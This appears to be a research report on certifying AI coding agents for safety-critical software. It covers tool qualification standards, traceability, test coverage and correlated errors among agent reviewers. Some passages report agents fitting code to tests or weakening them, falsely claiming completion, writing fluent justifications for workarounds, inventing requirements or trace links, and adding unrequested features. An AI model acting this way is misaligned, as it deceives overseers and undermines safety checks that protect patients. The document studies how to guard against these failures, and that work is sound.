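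The user then tests the tool in its working environment, verifying it against the written requirements and validating that it meets the project's actual needs. Stricter levels add tests of abnormal inputs and measurements of how thoroughly the tests exercised the tool's own code. With an ordinary code generator, engineers can sort inputs into classes that the tool handles in the same way, then test examples from each. Nobody knows what those classes are for a language model, so a correct result for morphine is weak evidence that the result for fentanyl will be correct. Measuring coverage of the model's code helps little, because the model runs nearly the same arithmetic whether its answer is right or wrong.

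TQL-5 is more promising because it requires no knowledge of how the tool works internally. Pothon's 2013 guide adds that a developer who lacks the records for TQL-4 can qualify the tool at TQL-5 and claim less credit. Someone using a model will usually lack those records. An agent that only checks units in the limits table might qualify at TQL-5. According to Pothon, the committee behind DO-330 wanted assurance that tools are at least as dependable as the manual work they replace. On that basis, there would be a reasonable case for qualifying a reviewing agent that found more planted faults than experienced human reviewers. But the objectives in DO-330 concern compliance with requirements, not error rates, so the manufacturer and the regulator would still have to agree on how many missed faults to allow.

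Managing version changes is harder. If a qualified tool or its working environment changes, the FAA's circular calls for an analysis of the change's impact. IEC 61508 requires each new version to be qualified, although evidence from an earlier version can carry over if the differences are unlikely to matter. *Foundation Models for Software Engineering of Cyber-Physical Systems* (2025) points out that qualification is slow and expensive, while vendors release new models quickly.

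Even a patient manufacturer would struggle with the impact analysis. The release notes for a new compiler list the features that changed, so engineers can retest those. Retraining a model can change its behaviour on any task, and engineers cannot work out which behaviours to retest by comparing the old and new weights (the numbers that training adjusts). An agent's behaviour also depends on its instructions and on the tools and files it can access. For example, Sumner changed the behaviour of the Bun review agents by giving them new instructions, without changing the weights. If those agents had been qualified tools, that edit would have called for an impact analysis too.

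Users of a qualified tool also need to know its errors. A compiler maker can publish a list of faults and the conditions that trigger each one, so programmers can avoid those conditions. Model vendors also publish known weaknesses, such as false claims of completion, but these are tendencies without a definite trigger, so a pump maker who reads that a model sometimes overstates its success can't tell which reports to distrust.

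The most familiar objection to qualifying agents is that their output is not repeatable. DO-178B, the 1992 edition of the aviation standard, allowed developers to qualify only deterministic tools, which give the same output for the same input in the same environment. In *AI-Based Tooling*, slides for a workshop on open-source software in safety-critical systems, Charrier (2026) of the software company Wind River argues that AI's probabilistic output does not really fit the predictability that qualification assumes. Charrier concludes that a human must stay in the loop until the qualification standard changes. This is a practitioner's judgement, and the slides give no measurements to support it.

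Engineers can remove much of the variation by turning off the partly random way a language model normally chooses each word. Small rounding differences may remain when a server processes several users' requests together, and a single changed word can lead an agent to take different actions. A manufacturer that runs the model on its own hardware with the right settings can make it repeat its output exactly. However, a repeatable model can still be unpredictable or wrong. Changing "limit" to "maximum" in the request might produce different code, and a model that misses the note about micrograms would miss it on every identical run.

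### Fixed weights and recorded outputs

A manufacturer can at least decide when its model changes, by running a downloaded model on its own machines or paying a vendor to keep one version available. iTeh Standards' *Railway Applications* reproduces part of an April 2026 draft amendment to EN 50716. For tools that rely on changing models, data sets or outside services, the draft advises developers to record the versions and to consider keeping local copies in case the vendor withdraws the tool.

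Freezing the weights makes a qualification argument possible, because the model used in development is the same one that passed the tests. It does not supply the missing requirements or the list of known errors. A frozen model also keeps its faults, including any vulnerability to hidden instructions that a newer version has fixed, so the manufacturer would sometimes have to choose between a qualified model and a better one.

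If the manufacturer records an agent's output, the agent doesn't have to be able to write the same code again. A compiler runs every time someone builds the program, but an agent needs to write a piece of code only once. The manufacturer can save that code, along with the instructions and files the agent used, and build every later release from the saved copy. The records would also help an investigator trace the wrong fentanyl limit back to the planner. The next change to the pump would need a new run of the agent. The records would not show that the saved code is correct, so the manufacturer still has to verify it, but once it does so fully, it no longer needs to qualify the agent.

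### Verifying the output instead

DO-330's supporting guidance describes this alternative for ordinary tools. The developer leaves the code generator unqualified, verifies everything it produces, and qualifies any tool that does part of the verifying. In Pothon's analysis, TQL-5 is enough for the checking tool at every software level, as long as the developer claims credit only for its source code checks. At level A, that means qualifying a tool against 14 objectives instead of 76.

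Pothon reports that the method has worked well for generators that produce fixed data, such as a configuration or a database, because engineers can define the whole output precisely. The pump's table of limits is data of this kind. The pharmacists could approve a list with a unit in every row, and a small conventional program could convert the units and compare all 200 drugs with the table in the finished software in a moment. It would catch an entry of 200 milligrams where the list had 200 micrograms. The checker's programmers would have to work from the pharmacists' list, since a checker based on the planner's document would repeat the planner's mistake. The checker would still accept a wrong number if the pharmacists had approved it.

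The new comparison and alarm code is harder to check this way. For complex output, Pothon expects a mixture of qualified tools, human review and analysis. A tool that checks code against its design typically would not determine the program's worst-case running time, memory use or arithmetic accuracy. A proof checker could do some of the work.

The manufacturer may want agents to write the checkers too. In a separate paper, the Forum for Aeronautical Software explains that a tool used to build or verify a TQL-1 to TQL-4 tool must itself be qualified if nobody verifies its output. This rule doesn't cover TQL-5 tools, so an unqualified agent could write the limits checker, which the manufacturer would then qualify through its own tests. But if one model wrote both the pump code and the checker, the same misunderstanding could appear in both.

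The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) has applied the same principle to AI. In a paper for a September 2026 meeting of Asia-Pacific aviation authorities, EASA (2026) writes that AI-based tools may not need qualification if their outputs are "fully and independently verified". If an organisation relies on an output in a safety-related activity without such verification, it should qualify the tool to a level that matches the risk. The paper describes an approach rather than a binding rule, and it covers AI tools in approved aviation organisations generally. It does not propose to ban coding agents or exempt them from the ordinary rule.

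*RISC-V Functional Safety for Autonomous Automotive Systems* (2026), a paper on certifying computer chips for cars, calls for stricter checks, with expert review and formal validation of all machine-generated certification documents before they become audit evidence. It reports that, as of April 2026, assessment bodies such as TÜV and UL had no formal criteria for accepting such evidence. A manufacturer that let agents write its safety documents would therefore have to persuade its assessor to accept them case by case.

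The main objection to leaving agents unqualified is that it removes much of the saving from using them. A qualified generator can reduce the testing its user has to do, because part of that testing took place during qualification. Pothon states that an unqualified generator allows no such reduction, even if people verify its source code. Verification accounts for 43 of the 71 objectives that DO-178C sets at level A, although objectives are only a rough guide to cost. Even if agents write the code for almost nothing, the developer still has to pay for all of this verification.

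The objection is strongest for large jobs. At 200 lines an hour, one careful reviewer would need 4,000 hours, or about two years of full-time work, to read GitHub's 800,000 lines of Rust once, which is far longer than the agents took to write them. The pump change might be a few hundred lines, which people could read in an afternoon, but writing it by hand would not have taken long either.

Qualified checkers can recover some of the saving because they run in seconds. The manufacturer could design the pump so that most future changes affect only the table of limits. An agent could then update a drug's limit, and the existing checker would verify the new table without anyone reading new code. This design would not help with a change to the alarm itself, where a mistake could disable protection for every drug.

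### Rules for AI in products and for AI as a tool

Standards bodies are revising their rules for AI, but much of this work concerns AI inside a product, such as a neural network that recognises a runway, rather than agents that write ordinary code.

The main aviation standard for AI products is being developed by EUROCAE, the European aviation standards body, as ED-324, and the US-based standards body SAE International will publish it as ARP6983. In August 2025, SAE International and EUROCAE's *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025) gave a target publication date of June 2026, but the working group's page, EUROCAE's *Artificial Intelligence*, still lists the document as a draft and now gives 31 December 2026. EUROCAE's *Annual Report 2025* describes the standard as covering AI embedded in aircraft and ground equipment, so developers should not expect it to settle how to qualify a coding agent, even after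 it is published.

EASA's Concept Paper on AI also focuses on systems in operation. The agency released Proposed Issue 03 on 3 June 2026 and took comments until 12 August. EASA says it extends the guidance to more AI techniques and to advanced automation, where the human user may be remote or absent. EASA still describes the issue as a proposal on its consultation page.

ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence* (2024), the technical report TR 5469, covers both AI that performs a safety function and AI that helps to design and develop one, but mostly concerns the first. It notes that mature safety standards do not deal with AI and that some explicitly forbid it. Its successor, the ISO/IEC TS 22440 series, was still in draft in June 2026 but should be more useful to a pump maker. According to BSI, one part will give examples of AI used to design, develop and verify safety functions. ELISA's *AI-based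 Tooling*, from the same workshop as Charrier's slides, lists an appendix on classifying and qualifying AI tools. Experts from the IEC committee responsible for IEC 61508 are helping to write the series, so its method may eventually influence many industries.

The draft amendment to EN 50716 mentions using AI to generate code from written specifications and test cases from requirements, and it notes that AI can form part of T1, T2 or T3 tools. It also clarifies that a table of techniques for designing safety functions, which includes an entry on AI, does not directly apply to support tools or to producing source code. A railway developer could no longer read that table as a rule against coding agents. But the amendment adds no technical requirements, so an agent that writes train software would have to meet the existing requirements for T3 tools. National members had until 26 June 2026 to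 respond, and iTeh Standards lists a publication date of April 2027.

The third edition of IEC 61508 may bring firmer requirements. Its 2025 committee draft adds a mandatory annex on confidence in software support tools, with measures for planning their use, classifying them in the context of that use, and documenting them for users. The annex covers tools in general, so it could apply to agents without mentioning them.

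Aviation will take longer. DO-330 dates from December 2011, and EUROCAE's *Aviation Software Standards* gives a target of 30 June 2029 for the European revision, ED-215A. Developers who follow Charrier's advice to keep a human in the loop until the standard changes will be doing so for at least another two and a half years. EASA's approach gives developers more options in the meantime, since they can already use qualified conventional tools for part of the checking and people for the rest.

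## Requirements, traceability and tests for agent-written code

If a coding agent is unqualified, people and qualified tools must verify everything it writes. DO-178C sets out what this verification must show, starting with requirements, because a test can only compare a program with a statement of what the program should do.

### From system requirement to test

System requirements describe what the whole machine must do. High-level requirements cover the software's share of that, and low-level requirements are detailed enough for a programmer to write code from them directly. One chain for the pump might run as follows:

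- System requirement: the pump never delivers a drug faster than the limit the pharmacists approved.
- High-level requirement: the software refuses any fentanyl rate above 200 micrograms an hour and sounds the alarm.
- Low-level requirement: convert the entered rate to micrograms an hour, look up the drug's limit, and refuse if the rate is higher.
- Code: the function that does this.
- Tests: 200 micrograms an hour runs, and 200.1 sounds the alarm.

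Traceability means recorded links between these levels. *Fifty Years of Specification Completeness* (2026) explains that level A software needs links in both directions. Forward links lead from every system requirement to the code and tests that satisfy it, so a missing feature leaves a gap. Backward links lead from every piece of code to a requirement. Assessors object to code without a requirement as extraneous, even if it works perfectly. This rule is useful with agents, which sometimes build more than the developer asked for. If the coder adds a button that repeats the last dose, all the tests may still pass, but the button won't link to any requirement.

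In a NASA study for the FAA, Holloway and Graydon (2018), in *Explicate ’78*, set out the argument implicit in DO-178C level by level. These are the main additions at each level:

| Level | What the developer must also show |
|---|---|
| D | High-level requirements comply with the system requirements and trace to them. The finished program meets the high-level requirements and copes with abnormal inputs |
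| C | Low-level requirements, design and source code comply with the level above. Tests run every statement |
| B | Tests take every decision both ways. The design and code are verifiable and suit the target computer |
| A | Tests achieve modified condition/decision coverage (MC/DC). The developer checks any machine code that does not trace to the source code |

According to Rapita Systems, only 8 objectives at level C require independence, far fewer than at levels A and B. No objective at level D requires anyone to examine the source code.

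### Objectives that assume a human author

Many of the DO-178C objectives, such as the code's compliance with its low-level requirements, concern the finished work, so they apply in the same way whoever wrote the code. The standard specifies what developers must achieve but not how, as Umer (2025) notes in *A Practical Implementation of Customized Scrum-Based Agile Framework in Aerospace Software Development*. Umer describes an avionics team that worked in short cycles and still met the level A objectives. However, verification took more effort because the team repeated it in each cycle and often reworked the code. Agents can rework code with very little effort, so a manufacturer would have to limit how often they do it or pay for the extra verification.

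Other objectives suit human authors better than agents. Developers must follow written standards for requirements, design and code, and justify any deviation. Writing a justification takes a person some effort, but an agent can produce a fluent one for any deviation, as the Bun agents did for their workarounds. The independence objectives are also hard to apply when the agents are copies of one model.

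Handling derived requirements depends most on the author's judgement. Developers add these requirements because the level above left something open. For example, the pharmacists' list may not cover what the pump should do with a drug missing from it. A coder who applies the old limit of 10 milligrams an hour has made a safety decision. DO-178C requires developers to pass such decisions to the people who assess the safety of the whole system. This works only if the author notices making one, and agents often fill gaps with a plausible guess and carry on.

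DO-178C seldom gives reasons for its objectives, so it is hard to be sure which ones rely on habits that human authors have and agents lack. Holloway and Graydon repeatedly found no explanation of why a group of objectives was sufficient. They report that experts generally agreed that nearly all the objectives were needed, but not on the specific reasons.

### Statement, decision and MC/DC coverage

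Requirements coverage shows whether every requirement has tests, for both normal and abnormal inputs. Structural coverage then shows how much of the code those tests exercised. Hayhurst, Veerhusen and colleagues (2001), in *A Practical Tutorial on Modified Condition/Decision Coverage*, explain the three structural measures that aviation uses:

- Statement coverage (levels A to C): the tests run every statement at least once.
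- Decision coverage (levels A and B): every decision, such as the one in an "if" statement, comes out both true and false.
- MC/DC (level A): the tests also show that each condition within a decision can change the outcome by itself.

For example, a pump might deliver a drug only if the rate is within the limit and either the drug is known or a clinician has entered an override, and otherwise sound the alarm. This rule has three conditions, and four tests achieve modified condition/decision coverage (MC/DC).

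| Test | Rate within limit | Drug known | Override on | Correct result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Yes | Yes | No | Deliver |
| 2 | No | Yes | No | Refuse |
| 3 | Yes | No | No | Refuse |
| 4 | Yes | No | Yes | Deliver |

Tests 1 and 2 are enough for statement and decision coverage, because one starts the pump and the other sounds the alarm. But a program that checked only the rate would pass both. MC/DC requires a pair of tests for each condition that isolates its effect. Tests 1 and 2 differ only in the rate, tests 1 and 3 only in whether the drug is known, and tests 3 and 4 only in the override, and the correct result changes within each pair. The program that checked only the rate would fail test 3.

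MC/DC generally needs at least one more test than there are conditions, while the number of possible combinations doubles with every condition added. For the pump rule, that means four tests instead of eight. The saving is much larger for rules with many conditions. Hayhurst and colleagues report that, of 20,256 logical expressions in five airborne units, about 81% had a single condition, but two had 36 or more. At 100 tests a second, trying every combination of 36 inputs would take nearly 22 years.

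The four tests in the table miss one dangerous mistake. Suppose the coder misplaces the bracket and writes "(the rate is within the limit and the drug is known) or a clinician has overridden". The pump will then deliver at any rate once the override is on, but all four tests still pass, and they achieve full MC/DC on the faulty program as well. If test 2 instead used an excessive rate of an unknown drug with the override on, the four tests would catch the fault and still achieve MC/DC on the correct program.

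NASA advises engineers to rewrite requirements, where possible, so that they don't combine several conditions. Here the manufacturer could write two requirements: the pump never exceeds the limit, and it delivers an unknown drug only with an override. A tester checking the first would have good reason to try an excessive rate with the override on.

No kind of structural coverage detects a wrong requirement. Suppose the high-level requirement gives the fentanyl limit as 200 milligrams an hour, as in the planner's mistake. If the tester runs the four tests with that limit, the program passes them all and MC/DC is 100%.

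Holloway and Graydon warn that developers who follow DO-178C may correctly implement bad system requirements. The planner made its mistake one step later, when it turned the pharmacists' list into a high-level requirement. DO-178C has an objective for comparing those two levels, so a careful reviewer could catch the mistake. If the pharmacists had written "milligrams" in their list, only the separate safety assessment could have caught it.

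### Tests written from the requirements

Under DO-178C, developers should write tests from the requirements and then measure structural coverage. An agent told to reach 100% coverage may instead find the lines that no test has run, write tests that run them, and treat whatever the program does as correct. Hayhurst and colleagues explain that tests written from code cannot reveal a requirement that nobody implemented. When coverage analysis finds untested code, the developer should work out why. A test or a requirement may be missing, or the code may not belong in the program.

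*Who Verifies the Builder?* (Sion and April, 2026) compared the two approaches using current agents. A builder agent wrote three small services (for documents and payments, room booking, and equipment loans) and its own tests for them. Another agent, which had not seen the code, wrote tests from the specification. The researchers then ran both sets of tests on programs containing 46 planted faults, and repeated the experiment five times.

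The builder's tests caught 85.1% of the faults, and the tests that the testing agent wrote from the specification caught 90.6%. This rose to 95.4% after the testing agent read the code and added more tests. The improvement came from two of the three services, and on the third, all these sets of tests caught the same faults. The builder's programs were correct in all 15 runs, but its tests left out some subtle behaviour that its code got right, so a later change could have broken that behaviour without causing any test to fail.

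Writing tests from a specification can also expose gaps in it. Test 4 in the pump table needs a rate "within the limit" for an unknown drug, but the rule gives no limit for one. In Sion and April's study, the agent working from the specification raised at least one open question in 91% of runs. It still missed some questions, such as whether an administrator could read every user's documents.

Mutation testing measures how well a set of tests detects mistakes. A tool makes many copies of the program, each with one small deliberate error, and runs the tests on every copy. If a copy passes all the tests, they have missed its error. For example, the tool might change "at most the limit" to "less than the limit", which only a test at exactly the limit would catch. A copy with the misplaced bracket would pass tests 1 to 4, which would point the tester to the missing case.

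Sion and April cite research that found a correlation between catching these artificial errors and catching real ones. Coverage correlated only weakly with fault detection once researchers allowed for the number of tests. However, some altered copies behave exactly like the original, and somebody has to identify them. Mutation testing also treats the original program as correct, so it would not reveal the wrong fentanyl limit.

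Fuzzing feeds a program large numbers of random or malformed inputs, such as a negative rate or a drug name 10,000 letters long. It is good at finding crashes, which are wrong whatever the requirements. To find wrong doses, the tool needs a rule for judging each result. Property-based testing adds such a rule, for example "the pump never starts above the drug's limit", and checks it against thousands of combinations of drug, rate and override. This would probably find the misplaced bracket quickly, but it would miss the fentanyl error if the tool took its limits from the pump's own table.

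### Acceptance tests outside the coder's reach

Acceptance tests determine whether a change is good enough to go forward. The coding agent should not be able to read or edit them, because agents sometimes fit their code to tests or weaken the tests. *Generating Automotive Code* (Kirchner and Knoll, 2025), an early attempt to generate cruise-control software, recommended hiding the details of failed unit tests from the model so that it would not fit its code to individual tests.

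The manufacturer could keep the acceptance tests where coding agents cannot read them and run them on machines that the agents do not control. The coder still needs enough information to fix a fault. In Sion and April's arrangement, it receives a counterexample but not the test. The pump's coder might learn that the pump started morphine at 50 milligrams an hour with the override on, although it must never exceed the drug's limit. Each counterexample shows the coder one case, so a long series would gradually reveal the tests. Sion and April allowed three rounds.

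Hidden tests can be wrong. Between 0.7% and 2.3% of the testing agents' tests required something that the specification did not. A larger problem was a fault in the researchers' test machinery that made 282 tests fail on every program. If every failure had been trusted, the most thorough set of tests would have blocked 14 of the 15 correct programs, and 8 even after the researchers fixed the fault. In one run, the builder worked out from the counterexamples that the tests were not running properly and did not change its code.

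The pump's coder should therefore be able to dispute a failed test, and a person should decide who is right. The study could not show how often hidden tests would stop a dangerous release, because the builder never produced a faulty program. It also used small Python services, which are much simpler than a real device.

### Static analysis and coding rules

Static analysis examines source code without running it. It can find unreachable code, unused variables and risky number conversions, even on paths that no test has taken, but it cannot show whether a limit in the code, such as 200, is the right one.

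Coding rules ban constructs that often cause trouble. The best-known set comes from MISRA, which began as a motor industry group and publishes guidelines for C and C++. One MISRA rule forbids a program from silently converting a signed number to an unsigned one. If the pump software used −1 to mean "no rate entered", such a conversion could turn it into 65,535.

Early chatbots broke these rules even when told to follow them. Umer (2025), in *Comparative Analysis of the Code Generated by Popular Large Language Models (LLMs)*, asked five chatbots for fully compliant code and got programs of 52 to 69 lines, each with 13 to 67 violations.

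*Generation and Verification* (Zinovyeva, Taleb and colleagues, 2026) went much further by using production code from AUMOVIO, a car parts supplier. The researchers, from Amazon Web Services and AUMOVIO, built an assistant with separate tools to generate, edit and verify code. Developers can run the verification tool themselves on any code, because a check is not reliable if an agent can skip it.

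The researchers collected more than 6,000 functions, each with the requirements it had to satisfy, and kept 822 for evaluation. They gave every model the same requirements and coding rules. They also trained two versions of the open model Qwen3 32B on AUMOVIO's code, one of them on a "curated" collection without near-duplicates. They then counted rule violations with simple pattern checkers inspired by MISRA and the automotive standard AUTOSAR. The table gives the average per function.

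| Who wrote the code | C, coding rules | C, architecture rules | C++, coding rules | C++, architecture rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 32B, prompted only | 1.22 | 0.54 | 1.73 | 0.10 |
| Qwen3 32B, trained | 1.31 | 0.84 | 1.81 | 0.09 |
| Qwen3 32B, trained on curated code | 1.67 | 1.67 | 1.25 | 0.02 |
| Claude Sonnet 4, prompted only | 1.80 | 1.84 | 2.61 | 0.12 |
| Amazon Nova Pro, prompted only | 1.63 | 1.48 | 2.88 | 0.24 |
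| AUMOVIO's engineers | 2.45 | 2.20 | 0.84 | 0.06 |

Every model scored better on the C rules than the engineers whose code is in production vehicles, but Zinovyeva and colleagues do not conclude that the models wrote safer code. Generated functions tended to check every input again, which raised their scores. Engineers often left out a check because another part of the program had already done it, and the checkers counted that as a violation. Repeated checks also take up memory and make timing harder to analyse. The engineers did best on the C++ rules, which depend more on the company's own conventions.

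Nine AUMOVIO developers then used the assistant on their own projects for two weeks and rated it 3.89 out of 5 overall in a survey. The verification tool received 4 of the 10 votes for most-used tool, and the generating and editing tools received 3 each. Some developers also used the verification tool on code written by people. One of the nine thought the output always followed the rules, and five thought it did most of the time. Six of the eight who answered a question about the two types of model preferred the prompted ones, which included the fastest model.

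The researchers did not compile the generated functions, test them or check whether they met their requirements, so the study leaves open the most important question for a pump maker. The pilot was also small, its participants were volunteers, and nobody recorded how much generated code they kept. Newer models have replaced those in the table, but the problem with the checkers would remain, because a model can satisfy a checker's pattern without making the program safer.

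### False trace links

AUMOVIO uses a common form of trace link, in which a comment above each function cites the identifiers of its requirements and a separate database holds their full text. An agent can easily type a valid identifier above the wrong function. A simple completeness check would miss this error, because every requirement would still have code and a test, and every function would still have a requirement.

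On the pump, a function might cite the fentanyl requirement but never compare the rate with the limit. A test might cite the same requirement but check only that the alarm can sound. The coder might also invent a requirement to justify the repeat-dose button, which would defeat the rule against extraneous code. All of this can happen without any intent to deceive, because an agent told to make everything traceable may choose the identifier that seems closest.

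Compliance software can make traceability links look convincing. In *Implementation of the Collision Avoidance System for DO-178C Compliance* (2025), the program TBmanager lists seven objectives for high-level requirements, including traceability, as "Fulfilled", with 100% of their placeholders filled. This display helps find missing documents, but someone still has to read the documents to judge whether they meet the objectives.

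Agents can generate traceability links themselves. *Model-Driven Discipline for Multi-Agent LLMs* (Wei, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) describes a system in which agents turn requirements into design models and record which requirement led to each part. The system also stores a hash of each requirement, a short code computed from its text. If someone edits the requirement, the hash no longer matches, and the links show which parts of the design to recheck. This check catches links that may be out of date, but not links that were wrong from the start.

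The system's agents for checking and repairing output were better at correcting form than meaning. With the model DeepSeek-V4, they raised the share of valid design languages (the notations in which the system writes its models) from 50% to 100%, but the match with an expert's version barely changed, from 0.93 to 0.91 on a scale where 1 is perfect. These figures are for the designs, not the trace links, but a trace link can also be valid in form and wrong in content.

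Engineers can check the links between code and tests by running the tests. For the fentanyl requirement, they can run only the linked tests and see whether these reach the linked function. They can then break the function on purpose, as in mutation testing, by removing the comparison with the limit. If no linked test fails, either a link is wrong or the tests are too weak.

This method does not work for links between requirements, because there is no program to run. Someone who understands the subject has to read both requirements, including any notes, such as the pharmacists' note about micrograms.

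## Whether agents can check one another independently

The manufacturer could give that reading to a second agent, but it helps only if it catches errors that the first one missed. If both agents tend to overlook the same things, the pump could pass two reviews and be little safer than after one.

### Author, verifier and assessor

DO-178C's requirement for a verifier other than the developer has a counterpart for tools. The Forum for Aeronautical Software interprets it in EUROCAE's *Independence Meaning for DO-330/ED-215 Annex A Table T-0 Objective 5* (2024), which is not official policy. The Forum advises that the developers of a TQL-1 or TQL-2 tool should not write the test cases that verify it in its working environment.

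IEC 61508 also requires an assessor to judge whether the system has achieved functional safety. Yokogawa's *Functional Safety Assessments* reproduces the standard's scale for how independent the assessor must be, which rises with the SIL from an independent person to an independent department to an independent organisation. In Intertek's *A Closer Look at Clause 8 of IEC 61508-1* (2026), a trainer reports that many engineers misunderstand this scale and that an arrangement acceptable at SIL 2 may not be enough at SIL 3.

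Independent verification and validation involves three kinds of independence, according to NASA's *SWE-141*. Verifiers must take no part in development (technical independence), answer to a separate chain of command and choose what to examine (managerial independence), and have a budget that the developers don't control (financial independence). NASA blames the loss of the Mars Climate Orbiter in 1999 partly on a lack of thorough independent validation. The error behind the loss resembled the pump's, because one program supplied thrust data in pound-force units and another read them as metric.

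A reviewing agent could have managerial and financial independence if another department ran it, wrote its instructions and paid for it, but it would have neither if the coding team's manager could reword those instructions until the agent approved the code.

Technical independence is harder. Each copy of a model starts with no memory of the others' work, so a reviewing copy did not develop the code in the ordinary sense. But the copies have identical training, whereas two engineers differ in training and experience, so one may notice what the other overlooks. A regulator that counted two copies as two people would follow the wording of the rule but lose much of its benefit.

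### The arithmetic of a second check

Suppose each of two checkers misses a fault with probability q. If their misses are unrelated, both miss it with probability q². If their misses have correlation r, the probability is

q² + r·q(1−q).

The second term is the covariance of the two misses, which is r multiplied by q(1−q), the variance of a single miss. At r = 0 the checkers' misses are unrelated, and at r = 1 they always miss the same faults. For checkers that each miss 10% of faults, the results are:

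| Correlation r | Faults that both miss | Share of the first checker's misses that the second catches |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1% | 90% |
| 0.1 | 1.9% | 81% |
| 0.3 | 3.7% | 63% |
| 0.5 | 5.5% | 45% |
| 1 | 10% | 0% |

If two checkers each miss 10% of faults and their misses have a correlation of r = 0.5, the second catches fewer than half of the faults that the first misses. Halving both miss rates to 5% would reduce the share of faults that both miss to 2.6%, which is still worse than the 1% for two unrelated checkers that each miss 10%.

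Correlation between checkers' misses raises the risk of a joint miss by a larger factor when the checkers are very good. If two checkers each miss one fault in 1,000, even a correlation of r = 0.01 makes them 11 times as likely to miss the same fault as they would be if their misses were independent. So small a correlation is hard to detect. Butler and Finelli argue in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* that experiments cannot justify an assumption of independence at the reliability that life-critical software needs.

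### Faults that are hard for everyone

Two checkers can make correlated errors without communicating. Eckhardt and Lee (1985) showed this for separately written programs that fail on the same input, and their mathematics also applies to checkers that miss the same fault.

Let θ be the probability that a randomly chosen checker misses a particular fault. Some faults are harder to find than others, so θ varies, and its average over all faults is q. Two checkers working separately both miss a given fault with probability θ². Averaged over all faults, this probability is q² plus the variance of θ, so it is higher than q² unless every fault is equally hard to find.

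Suppose nine in ten faults are easy and a checker misses 5% of them, while one in ten is hard and a checker misses 55% of them. The overall miss rate is again 10%, but two such checkers both miss 3.25% of faults, more than three times the 1% given by q². This corresponds to r = 0.25, and the correlation comes entirely from differences in how hard the faults are to detect.

Testing the pump before the review would remove many of the easy faults. If it removed all of them, two agents would both miss about 30% of the remaining faults. *The Effect of Testing on Reliability of Fault-Tolerant Software* examines a related trade-off for separately written programs, in which debugging makes each version more reliable but may make the versions less diverse.

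The model also suggests combining checkers that tend to miss different faults. If one checker easily detects the faults that the other tends to miss, the correlation between their failures can fall to zero or even become negative.

### The Knight–Leveson experiment

*An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (Knight and Leveson, 1986) is the best-known test of independence. It examined N-version programming, in which several separately written programs run side by side and vote on each answer. Designers had hoped that faults in different programs would rarely coincide.

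Twenty-seven students, nine at the University of Virginia and 18 at the University of California, Irvine, each wrote a program from the same specification. The program's task was to determine from radar readings whether to launch an interceptor against a missile. The researchers told the students not to discuss the work. Each program had to pass 200 random tests, and the researchers used a different set for each one because a common set could have filtered out shared faults. They then ran all 27 programs on a million random inputs and compared 241 results per input with those of a heavily tested reference program.

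Six of the programs never failed, and 23 were right on more than 99.9% of inputs. But two or more failed together on 1,255 inputs, including two inputs on which eight failed. Independent failures would have produced about 127 such inputs, by the calculation in Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026). The observed number was about 100 standard deviations above that, and Knight and Leveson needed only 2.33 to reject independence.

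About half of the faults involved two or more programs. Four students assumed that comparing the cosines of two angles was the same as comparing the angles, which is false when a computer rounds numbers. Others forgot one of the two possible cases when checking whether three points lay on a line. Knight and Leveson attributed these faults to gaps in the students' knowledge of mathematics, since they found nothing wrong with the specification. Separating the students did not help, as every shared fault that Knight and Leveson analysed occurred at both universities.

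Algirdas Avizienis of UCLA, a leading advocate of N-version programming, and several former students disputed the result. They argued that the programs were small, the testing was inadequate and the development process was too casual to count as real N-version programming. They also said their own study had found few identical faults.

In *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, Knight and Leveson answered that the UCLA study had never tested whether failures were independent. Counting identical faults could not show this, because quite different faults can make two programs fail on the same input. The strongest evidence in their favour was a separate NASA experiment with 20 programs, which also rejected independence. It used a process much like UCLA's, and one of the critics took part in it.

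The reply also contains evidence in favour of voting. In the original experiment, a single program failed on average 0.0007 of the time and a group of three failed 0.00004 of the time, an improvement of nearly 18 times. Knight and Leveson objected to claims of extreme reliability based on multiplying the failure rates together, but they never concluded that multiple versions were useless.

### The experiment repeated with coding agents

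Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026), in *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, gave the same specification to five agent systems running 23 models and asked each combination for programs in Python, Rust and Pascal. Of 69 attempts, 48 passed all 200 acceptance tests. On a million new inputs, 27 of the 48 programs never failed. Two or more programs failed together on 429 inputs, compared with about 115 expected if they had failed independently.

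Most of the shared failures came from one geometry error. The program had to find the smallest circle enclosing three points, but many agents calculated the circle passing through all three, which is often larger. Changing the vendor or the programming language did not remove this mistake. When both programs in a pair had failures, they failed on exactly the same inputs in 55% of pairs from different agent systems and 65% of pairs from the same system.

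Voting in groups of three programs reduced the average number of failures from 387 to 131, and 68% of groups never failed. Ron and colleagues see this as strong support for the method. However, 87% of the groups that never failed had at least two perfect programs, so they could not lose a vote. Voting was very effective against unusual faults, since the worst single program failed 10,469 times and the worst group only 419. It did little against the common fault, and the worst group's 419 failures occurred when a majority of its programs had made the same mistake.

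The experiment used one small problem whose specification has been public for decades, so the models may have seen it in training. It also tested agents as authors, not reviewers. Writing a program and finding a fault in someone else's are different skills, so correlated errors among authors do not prove that reviewers' errors will be equally correlated.

### Shared errors across models

Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) measured how often models give the same wrong answer in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*. They compared 71 models on 14,042 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, compared with a third of the time if they had chosen among the wrong answers at random. In a second collection, with 349 models, the rate was 42%, compared with 13% for random choices.

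Models from the same company or with the same basic architecture agreed more often. More accurate models also agreed more often, even when they came from different companies. Better reviewers may therefore miss fewer faults, but a larger share of the faults they miss may be the same. Using models from different companies doesn't guarantee that their errors will differ. One Google model and one from the company Writer gave the same answer on 99.87% of the questions that both got wrong, although Kim and colleagues knew of no public connection between them.

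The 60% cannot be used as r in the formula, because it covers only questions that both models got wrong, and r also depends on how often one model is wrong while the other is right. The questions were not about code, and newer models have replaced the ones tested. Kim and colleagues also used one model's answers to grade other models. The grader gave credit for wrong answers that matched its own, so it overrated models less accurate than itself, especially those from the same company. A reviewing agent could similarly approve a coding agent's mistake if it would make the same mistake itself.

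### Agents as code reviewers

There is good evidence that agent review can find real faults, even when a model reviews its own work. *Cross-Model LLM Code Review* (Xiang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested two models, Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 (run in OpenAI's coding tool Codex), on 116 programming contest problems. One model wrote each program, then a reviewer that could not run any code submitted a final version.

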